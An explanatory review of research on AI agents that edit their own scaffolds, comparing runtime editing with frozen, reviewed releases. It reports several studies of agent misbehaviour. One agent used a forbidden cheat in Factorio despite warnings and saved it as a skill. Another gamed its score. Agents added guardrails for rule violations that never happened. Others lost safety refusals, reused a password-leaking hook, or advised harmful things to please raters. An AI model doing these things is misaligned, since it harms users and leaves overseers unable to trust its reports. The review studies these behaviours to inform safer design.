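The agents did follow the files. They used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. Most of the model-written files included an overview of the repository, but this did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner, because they could already find it by searching. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting such files to requirements that an agent could not find elsewhere in the repository. Hidden tests may miss some of a file's value, such as helping agents write code that follows the team's conventions.

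Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on success when testing existing repository files with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The experiment had only 17 tasks, so it could have missed an effect of 10 points. After reading the attempts that came closest to passing, Khatri concluded that the agents had lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the repository.

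One file, which included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did save time. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards, but a single fact about the environment could plausibly have this benefit.

### When is a lesson worth saving?

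A saved lesson can help on one later task and do harm on another. Suppose it raises the success rate by g points where it is right, and lowers it by h points where it is wrong or out of place. If it is right in a share q of its uses, its average effect is

q × g − (1 − q) × h,

which is positive only if q is greater than h / (g + h). If a right lesson adds 5 points and a wrong one costs 10 (invented figures), two thirds of its uses must be right just to break even.

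Reliable feedback raises q because the agent is less likely to draw the wrong conclusion. An agent can also test a lesson before saving it. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give each lesson a condition that specifies when it applies. They then test the lesson on three sets of tasks: some it should help with, some that look similar but where it may not apply, and some the agent already solves. The agent saves the lesson only if it helps enough on the first set and does little damage on the other two. If a useful lesson fails because it is too broad, the system narrows the condition once and tests it again. With this procedure, 3.6% of the saved lessons turned out to be harmful. In a preliminary study without the tests, broad lessons did much more damage than specific ones. The method needs tasks with automatic checks and extra runs for every lesson, which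 an assistant answering one person's emails would rarely have.

Recurring tasks also raise q, since a lesson is more likely to fit work that resembles its source. Each reuse also helps justify the effort of writing the lesson. ACE and ReasoningBank had their largest gains on benchmarks whose tasks involve the same few apps and websites. When scaffold searches on Terminal-Bench recorded facts about single tasks, the success rate on other tasks did not change.

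The gain g depends on what the model would have done without the lesson. Telling a model to check its work adds little because current models already do that, and an overview of a repository only repeats what the model would find by searching. A lesson helps more when it records something the model cannot know from training and may waste an attempt finding out, such as the page size of a shop's order list or the running time of a test suite. A developer could write many such facts into a frozen scaffold before release, but facts about a particular user's systems are harder to supply in advance unless the user writes them down.

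## Can developers search for a scaffold first and freeze it afterwards at no loss?

A developer can discover before deployment some of what an agent would otherwise learn while deployed. Most of the large gains in this field came from searches before deployment, and the headline scores for the Darwin Gödel Machine, Gödel Agent, SICA, Meta-Harness and AHE all come from scaffolds that were no longer changing. These scores measure the gains a developer keeps after freezing a scaffold, but not how much more the agent would have gained by continuing to edit it.

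The argument is sound but incomplete. The cost of freezing is R − F, the best runtime-editing agent's score minus the best frozen agent's, and these studies measure only F. A frozen agent could keep everything its search found and still score lower than one that continues editing. The benchmarks also favor the frozen agent, because the test tasks usually come from the same collection as the search tasks.

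### Frozen scaffolds on problems they had not met

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a frozen scaffold keeps its gain on earlier and later editions of the same exam. Several models each had four hours to improve a Python scaffold that could call GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times to answer each competition maths problem. The editing models got feedback only on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Du and colleagues then froze each scaffold and ran it three times on the 2023, 2024 and 2026 problems.

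One of the editors, MLExpert, is a Qwen model that the researchers had trained to run machine-learning experiments. MLExpert-SFT is the same model at an earlier stage of that training. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Scaffold | AIME 2025 (search) | Other years (held out) | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, a single query | 21.1 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote among five answers | 24.4 | 24.8 | 5.0 |
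| Edited by the untrained Qwen model | 28.9 | 23.3 | 5.7 |
| Edited by MLExpert-SFT | 37.8 | 38.1 | 3.5 |
| Edited by Kimi K3 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 8.7 |
| Edited by MLExpert | 46.7 | 43.7 | 8.4 |
| Edited by GLM-5.3 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 9.4 |

The four best scaffolds beat the seed by an average of about 23 points in the search and 22 on the other years, so the frozen scaffolds kept almost all of their gain on new problems of the same kind. They also beat the vote by 13 to 23 points. Three of them made more calls than the vote, but MLExpert-SFT's scaffold made fewer and still won by 13 points, so extra calls can't fully explain the lead.

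Gideoni and colleagues had found the opposite with the same small model and limit of ten calls. None of their searched scaffolds beat a plain vote on held-out questions. Stronger editors may explain the difference. The untrained Qwen model's scaffold did slightly worse than the vote here too. Each editor made only one search, so the ranking among the four is uncertain. Nobody tried the vote with a better prompt than the seed's. AIME also changes little from year to year, which makes it an easy case for freezing.

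In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) gave their agent no benchmark tasks or scores during the search. The agent improves its own code by studying records of its earlier attempts to do so. In each of ten generations, two versions of the agent each receive a copy of their own code and the records of the previous generation's edits. One has instructions to look for missing abilities, and the other to get better at changing course when something fails. For instance, if a long record is hard to read, the agent may write a search tool, which the next generation inherits.

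Yang and colleagues froze both final agents and tested them on three benchmarks with two model families. The two agents' average score beat the seed's in all six combinations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the seed scored 43.8%, one agent scored 55.1%, and the other scored only 44.9%, so a developer would still need a test to choose between them.

Yang and colleagues also ran two ordinary searches from the same seed, scoring every revision on ten SWE-bench tasks. Averaged over two benchmarks and two model families, the seed solved 70.0% of the comparison tasks, and the four searched agents, two from each approach, solved between 72.4% and 73.6%. The searches without scores cost $4 to $7, and the scored ones $8 to $12. Ten tasks are too few to show reliably which revision is better, so the scored searches are a weak baseline. The seed was also weak, since they adapted it from the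 Darwin Gödel Machine's, and the search soon added the same kinds of viewing and editing tools.

Still, the result bears on a common worry about freezing, that developers can only prepare an agent for tasks they have thought of. These agents had not prepared for any particular task, yet they got better at handling bug reports in eight programming languages. In a separate comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with DeepSeek V4 Flash and more generous limits, one of them solved 82.0% of the tasks, matching OpenAI's Codex, the best of the nine other scaffolds. Developers can evidently find generally useful tools in advance.

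### Tools that an agent builds and throws away

The case for runtime editing is strongest when tasks differ from any the developer could have used in the search. For example, a bug may involve an obscure file format that no general-purpose scaffold has a tool for. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built for such situations. It starts from the minimal mini-SWE-agent, with instructions on how to write a tool as a script. After every step, a fixed message prompts it to consider whether a new or better tool would help. On one task, the agent had to fix how a library catalogue handled MARC files, a binary format for bibliographic records, and it wrote a script that prints them in readable form.

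Across four models, from GPT-5 mini to Gemini 3 Pro, Live-SWE-agent scored 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the published results for plain mini-SWE-agent with the same models. Its best score was 77.4%, compared with 74.2% for mini-SWE-agent. The average cost per task was similar, ranging from one cent less than mini-SWE-agent's to 12 cents more. On SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, which has hand-built viewing and editing tools.

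Xia and colleagues describe this as an agent evolving "on the fly", but the agent discards its tools when the task ends, and they mention keeping them only as future work. By the definition used here, it is not self-editing, and a frozen agent could do the same. A few lines of fixed instructions produced the gain. In a test on 50 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without tool-building, 64% when only the opening prompt suggested it, and 76% with a reminder after each step. These differences are probably inflated, since the gain on all 500 tasks was under 5 points. A developer could still write that reminder into any scaffold and freeze it. It doesn't suit every model, though, and GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 tasks because it often got stuck in a loop.

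### Editing during one very long task

Continual Harness goes further by using a model called the refiner to rewrite the agent's prompt, memory, skills and sub-agents at regular intervals while the agent keeps working, with no restart, according to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The method grew out of an experiment with Gemini playing Pokémon games. In *Continual Harness*, a developer of the method posting as milkkarten (2026) recalls that a person edited the scaffold at first. By the time the model played Pokémon Crystal, it was naming its own strategies and saving useful routines itself.

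Continual Harness's edits last for the whole game, far longer than Live-SWE-agent's scripts. Starting from nothing, it closed most of the gap to a fixed scaffold that experts had built by hand for the game, but the fixed scaffold still did better. The experts knew Pokémon, and developers lack that kind of knowledge when the work is new. With the weaker Gemini Flash-Lite, progress stalled below 20%.

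Continual Harness is also part of Prime Agent, an open-source scaffold from the company Prime Intellect. In the company's launch post, *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and Thomas report a score of 95.5% with Claude Opus 5 on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and they say this is above the human expert baseline. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in the accompanying paper, also titled *Prime Agent*, that the score rose from 30%.

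That 65-point difference does not measure what self-editing adds. The 30% is a published score from outside the experiment. Karten and colleagues used it because their own runs in the models' usual scaffolds scored even lower, and they write that such figures "situate the result rather than isolate a causal harness effect". The budgets also differed, which matters because the paper presents the games as a test of how well models turn more tokens and money into progress. Prime Agent differs from an ordinary scaffold in several other ways too, such as giving the model a permanent Python session and letting it start sub-agents that message each other. No one has published a run with only the lasting edits switched off.

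By default, Prime Agent's new memories and skills last for one session, but the agent can ask to save them globally so that later sessions load them too. The base prompt stays fixed in either case. A developer could therefore freeze Prime Agent by disabling global entries while still letting it learn within a game.

Some evidence suggests that this learning matters. Karten (*Continual Harness*) reports in a separate post on ARC-AGI-3 that 62% of the agent's actions across 25 games came from skills it had saved. That alone doesn't prove a benefit, but the VISTA experiment found that letting the agent edit its scaffold helped a lot in the same games. In both cases, the agent used its edits later in the same game. If a task runs for days, the agent can still edit itself a lot under a freeze that only bans carrying changes over to the next task.

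Outside these games, Prime Agent did about as well as fixed scaffolds. On nine tests involving long documents and long programming tasks, Opus 5 scored higher in Prime Agent than in Claude Code on six, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in Prime Agent than in Codex on six. Most margins were small, and Karten and colleagues give no error ranges. In a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, the differences between scaffolds were small compared with the noise.

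One of their runs also shows that an agent may save a way of cheating when nobody reviews its edits. In the factory-building game Factorio, the agent discovered a server command that put materials straight into its machines. It used the command despite repeated warnings against cheating and saved it as a reusable skill.

### The same method with and without a freeze

The cleanest estimate of R − F would come from running one method with and without freezing its scaffold, with everything else equal. Zhang and colleagues' AppWorld test of ACE comes close. On average, a playbook frozen after training did as well as one that kept growing.

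That average combines opposite results, as the frozen playbook did 6.6 points better on normal tasks but 8.7 points worse on challenge tasks. Continued editing may help with unfamiliar tasks but add clutter to a playbook that already works well on familiar ones.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Auto-Harness*, tested freezing the scaffold on three streams of tasks, each in chronological order. One has 5,075 bets on prediction markets from February 2026, and another has 261 security challenges dating from 2011 to 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the tasks, and Opus 4.6 studies the results and revises the scaffold after each batch of up to 100 bets or 20 challenges. The third stream, of forecasting questions, leaked some answers to Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

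Their full system got 80.9% of the bets right, compared with 22.2% for Sonnet in the unedited scaffold. However, a declined bet counts as wrong, and the unedited agent declined more than two thirds of the bets. A fixed rule that always backs the market's favourite got 72.0%, so telling the agent to follow that rule would have gained about 50 of the 59 points. On the security challenges, the success rate rose from 37.2% to 50.2%, which no such rule explains. OctoTools, a frozen set of hand-built tools, scored 36.0% there, though it wasn't designed for security work.

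These comparisons are with a scaffold that nobody had tuned. Liu and colleagues therefore also took scaffolds from partway through a stream, froze them, and ran them on the same later tasks as the versions that kept changing. To measure how much the work had changed in the meantime, they compared the new batch, B, with the tasks before the last update, A, using the energy distance

E(A, B) = 2·d(A, B) − d(A, A) − d(B, B),

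where d is the average difference between two tasks, one from each group named. If tasks from different groups differ by 0.5 on average and tasks within either group by 0.3 (invented figures), the distance is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the two groups are alike, it is about zero.

The frozen scaffolds fell further behind as this distance grew, with a correlation of −0.53. This is the most direct evidence that freezing loses something when the work changes. The correlation doesn't show how much is lost, though, and it accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation. The replays cover two streams and one editing history per method. The updating scaffolds also used extra computation for their edits, computation that the frozen ones could have used for further attempts. The stored records of the betting runs contained the outcomes of the bets, so the editor may have seen some answers early,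 a problem Liu and colleagues leave unresolved.

Updating did not always help either. Four of sixteen editing runs ended worse than the unedited agent. An adapted version of the SkillOS method was 19.6 points ahead on the bets at one stage but 20.7 points behind two stages later, because its growing instructions led it to decline almost everything.

### Releasing a new frozen version every few weeks

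In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the agent did not edit itself while it worked. A separate model revised the scaffold between batches. A developer could do the same with a person in the loop:

1. The deployed agent runs with a frozen scaffold and logs its failures.
2. The developer searches for a better scaffold offline, using those logs.
3. Reviewers read the changes, repeat the safety tests and compare the old and new versions on held-out tasks.
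4. The developer releases the new version, again frozen.

Such an update is easier to make than a new model because, as *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes, it reuses the deployed model and needs no retraining. *GUARD* (2026) automates much of the second step. It revises written rules, skills and memories over several rounds, using records of past work but not correct answers. It then selects one scaffold and freezes it for all new tasks. A test before each release would also have caught the collapse of SkillOS, and a reviewer might well have noticed a skill for creating materials from nothing in Factorio.

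The search no longer takes long. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) avoids most of the testing by having a model compare the code of two candidates at a time. Each comparison costs about 4 cents, while a full test on 50 exercises costs about $6. Starting from the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed, and with the same o3-mini doing the exercises, the search reached 35.1% on Polyglot in under five hours for about $150. Three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7%.

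A new model may also require a new search. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a scaffold developed with Claude Opus scored 68.4 with Gemini on office-style tasks, while the plain seed scaffold scored 73.9. In all ten comparisons, with equal numbers of rounds and candidates, the next search did better when it had access to records of earlier edits as well as the scaffold they had produced. A developer who re-releases regularly should therefore keep the history of each search along with the winning scaffold.

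What remains is the delay. Suppose that users' work changes every P weeks, and that each change creates a lesson worth g points until the next change. Search and review take V weeks, and the developer releases a version every T weeks. A lesson then waits V + T/2 weeks on average before it reaches users. If a runtime-editing agent would have learned it immediately, the average loss from the delay is

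g × (V + T/2) / P

points, provided that P is at least V + T, the longest possible wait.

In an invented example, a lesson is worth 3 percentage points, review takes two weeks and releases come every four weeks. The average wait is 2 + 4/2 = 4 weeks. If the work changes once a year, the average loss is 3 × 4 / 52, or about 0.2 points. If it changes every eight weeks, the loss is 1.5 points. With 1,000 tasks a week, each change causes 0.03 × 1,000 × 4 = 120 extra failures before the new version arrives. One week of review and weekly releases would reduce the wait to 1.5 weeks and the extra failures to 45.

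The formula favors runtime editing, since it assumes that the agent learns every lesson immediately and never learns a wrong one. But it also assumes that a lesson is still useful when it is released. All 5,075 prediction markets fell within 17 days, so a monthly release would have come too late for most or all of them. For work that changes that quickly, a developer would have to shorten the review to a day or two or accept the loss.

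Regular releases don't help with facts about a single user. A developer would not put the layout of one company's database into a scaffold for everyone, and may have no right to see the logs that reveal it. So unless the user supplies the fact, the frozen agent loses the full g points for as long as the job lasts.

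## What would different bans cost, and which losses would they prevent?

A developer who wants to restrict runtime editing does not have to freeze the whole scaffold. These four rules run from the loosest to the strictest, and each forbids everything that the looser ones forbid:

- A goal freeze fixes only the goal statement. The agent can still edit its working instructions, tools, control flow, skills and memory.
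- A prompt freeze fixes the whole system prompt. Tools, control flow, skills and memory stay open.
- A facts-only rule fixes everything except a memory of facts. The agent could record that a shop's order lists show 20 rows per page, but not the instruction to read every page before adding up, or a script that does so.
- A full freeze fixes everything, including the memory, until the developer reviews and releases the next version.

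Freezing an agent's goal should matter least when every task comes with its own goal, as a bug report does. It could matter most when the agent works alone for months on a vague assignment, such as a research project whose first question turns out to be badly posed. Freezing its prompt changes little if the agent can store the same advice as a skill, but a lot if the scaffold is little more than a prompt.

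The facts-only rule suits work with fixed procedures and changing details, such as customer service. It would hurt an agent that keeps encountering a file format its tools can't read, because the agent would have to write a new reader for every task. A full freeze does the least harm in stable, high-volume work such as processing invoices. It does the most harm when the environment is new, when the useful facts are specific to a single user, or when the agent works unattended for a long time.

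### How much would each rule give up?

The table gives each loss in points of success rate or score. "Measured" losses come from experiments that compared an agent that edited its scaffold with one that could not. "Inferred" losses come from related evidence, such as ablations.

| Rule | Repeated, familiar tasks | New or changing environments | Long unattended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal freeze | About 0 (inferred) | About 0 (inferred) | Unknown |
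| Prompt freeze | At most 3 (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Facts-only rule | At most 8 (inferred) | Unknown | 12 to 18, perhaps more (inferred) |
| Full freeze | −7 to +8 (measured) | 9 (measured), perhaps 25 (inferred) | 17 to 34 (measured) |

The 3-point limit on losses from a prompt freeze comes from ablations of finished scaffolds. Xu and colleagues' scaffold lost 1.5 points without its prompt-related files, and AHE's edited prompt seemed to hurt performance. In the chart study, the edited middleware alone came within 3 points of the full gain.

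On familiar work, the estimated effect of a full freeze ranges from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of up to 8.3. The frozen playbook beat the growing one by 6.6 points on ACE's normal AppWorld tasks, while memory added up to 8.3 points in ReasoningBank's original WebArena test. The 8.3 figure is probably too high, since memory lowered scores in the later test with shuffled tasks. In principle, the facts-only rule can't lower scores more than a full freeze, so 8 points is a rough ceiling on the loss from either ban.

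For new environments, the measured 9 points come from ACE's challenge tasks, and the 25 points come from E-Ledger, which lost that much without its stored rules about hidden side effects. A full freeze would cause a loss that large only if the developer could not discover those rules before release. The facts-only rule would let the agent keep the stored rules.

The figures for long tasks come from the VISTA experiment with the ARC-AGI-3 games. They apply only if the ban also covers notes and tools that the agent makes for use within a single task. VISTA's memory could hold strategies as well as facts, so a rule that allowed only facts might reduce performance more than the table shows.

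### Editing can weaken an agent's safeguards

The strategies lowered the share of harmful requests that Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused from 99.4% to 54.4%, and raised the share it carried out from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave seven models records of past actions and customer ratings in 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases on average with the records, and in none without them. One model advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. In a separate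 simulation of 100 customer interactions, the agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it became much less safe.

Those records contained only past actions and ratings, so the facts-only rule would need to allow facts about the environment but exclude records of what had pleased people. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* gives some support for such a rule, since it traces the decline in safety to saved experience being mostly about getting things done. But none of these studies tested a memory restricted to facts.

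Changes to control flow can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues ran AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, on a set of coding problems. The resulting workflow made three independent attempts and combined them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though this design looks harmless. The drop apparently happened because the combining step favored the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. AFlow's search happens before deployment, so a freeze alone would have locked this workflow in, and only a safety test before release would have caught the problem.

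In the same study, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of tests designed to expose security flaws. The study had no comparison with agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it is unclear how much of the danger came from saving the tools.

A skill saved during one user's request can also cause harm when the agent reuses it for another user. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, describe a user who asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone commits code. The hook sends files containing passwords to an outside server, and the agent saves it as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks, and the agent installs the leaking hook again. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method on sequences that mixed malicious and harmless tasks. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and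 15 then did harm in a new session with only harmless requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used no malicious requests. It tested personal assistants that could edit their instruction files, how they handled memory, or their tools and skills. Each assistant learned from ordinary tasks and then attempted others with editing switched off. Editing raised the share of completed tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the edited assistants failed a safety check in 43.9% of 720 tests, while the unedited ones failed none. A program had searched for tasks on which only the edited assistant would fail, so the 43.9% is not a base rate. The comparison is fairer over all 3,435 task versions that the program tried, though these still come from a search for failures. The edited assistants failed 32% of them and the unedited ones 24%.

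The assistants that could edit tools and skills failed most often, in 55.8% of the tests, compared with 38.8% for instruction files and 37.1% for memory. One self-written tool left private details in its output unless the caller asked it to remove them. A prompt freeze would still let agents edit their tools and skills. A goal freeze would have prevented few if any of the failures in these three studies, because they came from changes to how the agents worked.

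### Editing can also make an agent worse at its job

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent write skills while it worked through the same 50 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks five times. Without any checks, its library grew from 35 to 179 skills. The success rate rose from 48% to 62% by the third round, then fell to 50%. Bad skills misled the agent directly, and the agent also read them while writing new ones.

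When Shang and colleagues deleted the eight skills they blamed for the decline, the agent recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points it had lost. They conclude that such damage is irreversible, but this holds only for deleting individual skills. Restoring the complete library from the third round would have returned the agent to its peak, but would also have removed anything useful it had learned since. The decline is also uncertain, since it amounts to six tasks in a single run. On 200 short command-line tasks from another benchmark, the oversized library still raised the success rate from 57.5% to 65.5%.

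Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, define drift as the point at which a library makes an agent perform worse than it would with no skills. Their experiments don't support their claim that unlimited growth causes drift, because every library had a size limit. The only library that ended below the starting level had its skills deleted too early, after 20 uses instead of 100, and had just two left. With later pruning, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on held-out programming tasks rose from 25.8% to 58.4%.

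*SKILL-KD* (2026) has clearer examples of bad growth. One rule for reading numbers from documents first required the agent to keep units, then to drop them if they were already in the question, and later changed again for currencies. A spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules, some about particular cells in particular files. New skills can also push out old ones. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), an agent with a limited skill library got worse at algebra as it moved on to other areas of mathematics.

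An agent that edits its own scaffold may fix a problem that does not exist. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed five models the records of a simple board game in which every move was legal. The models could switch on several guards, including one that enforced a "special rule" the game did not have. When the records contained a harmless repetition that resembled a violation in other games, the models switched on this guard in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had never happened. Without the repetition, they never did. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. The mistake disappeared when the instructions stopped implying that the games had failed, or when they stated that the list of rules was complete.

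### The case for tests and rollback

Supporters of runtime editing can answer that these agents mostly saved whatever they wrote, and that a gate to screen new skills would keep the gains while removing much of the harm. Shang and colleagues tested a gate that checks each new skill's format, runs the agent with and without the skill on separate tasks, and asks a model to look for invented or unsafe advice. It then tests the skills together. With this gate, the success rate rose in every round and reached 72% with only 37 skills. That rate was measured on the same 50 tasks that produced the skills, so it is optimistic. On 25 held-out tasks, the gain was 12 percentage points, or three tasks.

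Mao and colleagues' gate screens for danger instead of poor performance. A model reads each new skill and removes or narrows its unsafe steps, and the agent later avoids skills with a high risk score. This cut harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. Usefulness stayed within 0.4 points of its level without the gate during learning, but fell in the new sessions. A second version, designed to preserve useful steps, cut harm by 16 points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points.

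Phantom fixes are also preventable. Wang and colleagues let their models add guards over four rounds. When the gate accepted any change that did not lower the score, 11 of 60 runs ended with the imaginary rule in force. When it accepted only guards that would have prevented a real failure, no run ended with that rule, and every run still adopted the guards it needed.

Rollback is harder than it sounds, because it requires a record of what was changed. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, for example, undoing the edit requires knowing that the limit was 30. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write edits for 600 artificial tasks. In tests, the model's own undo procedure failed to restore the earlier state for 197 of the 478 edits that worked. An algorithm with full knowledge of the earlier state and a larger set of undo operations could reverse 191 of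 those 197, so most of the failures were avoidable. However, the experiment covers only the scaffold itself, and restoring an old scaffold doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken elsewhere, such as sending an email.

### What the tests leave out

Supporters of a ban object that most gates measure task success, while a ban protects behaviour that the tasks don't test. AFlow's workflow won a search for better coding performance. Saved skills improved the agent's harmless work in 15 of Mao and colleagues' 21 combinations, but led it to complete more malicious tasks in 17. A gate that measured only usefulness would have approved many of these skills. The gate in *HarnessEvolve* (2026) checks for copied answers and for prompts stuffed with examples, which are sensible tests of quality but not of safety.

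A score can also rise without a matching gain in ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers saw one agent raise its score without solving the problem they had set it. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same method to evolve programs that play Gomoku, a board game won by getting five in a row. The score that guided the search doubled from the first version to the last. Yet when tested on a fixed set of positions, two of the last three versions had lost good moves and gained none, and the final one played almost exactly like its predecessor.

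This objection doesn't rule out gated editing, because a gate can include safety tests, as Mao and colleagues' does. But a test covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. The same is true of the tests before a reviewed release, and a reviewer could approve AFlow's innocent-looking workflow too. The freeze does leave fewer decisions to get wrong. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, safeguards halved the share of decisions that made an agent worse, from 12.4% to 6.2%. At that rate, an agent that made 20 such decisions would have a 72% chance of at least one bad one (1 − 0.938²⁰), if the errors were independent. A developer who releases a version every month makes 12 decisions a year, with more time for each.

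Monitoring can catch some of what a gate misses. Das and colleagues trained a monitor to read an assistant's written reasoning. It caught 71% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. For edited tools, it caught only 55%, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

No experiment has compared gated editing with a full freeze on both success and safety, using the same agent and budget. The SEABench results allow a rough comparison for editing without a gate. The edited assistants completed 11.5 more tasks per 100 and had about 8 more safety failures per 100, or roughly three extra completed tasks for every two extra failures. That would not be worthwhile if a failure exposed someone's medical records, but it might be if a failure produced a slightly careless calendar entry. The two rates come from different sets of tests, and both sets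 over-represent failures, so results in ordinary use should be better.

### The price of review and slower fixes

Gates also have drawbacks. With the safeguards in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, 16.5% of decisions missed a useful change, up from zero without them. In *Library Drift*, the agent with a managed library made 43% more model calls than the one that used no skills, and its runs took almost three times as long.

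A full freeze replaces those costs with reviewers' time and delay. The delay does the most harm when something breaks. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* that saved skills silently stop working when the services and software they rely on change. In an invented example, such a change makes 10% of an agent's 1,000 weekly tasks fail. Over the four-week average wait from the earlier release example, 400 tasks would fail. An emergency review that took one day would reduce this to about 14. If the day's work cost $800, each prevented failure would cost about $2.

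An emergency review helps only if someone notices the fault. Fan and colleagues built a checker that extracts a skill's assumptions about outside services and tests whether they still hold. In tests with known changes, it found 76% of the broken skills, and it raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. The checker edits nothing, so a developer could run it daily alongside a frozen agent.
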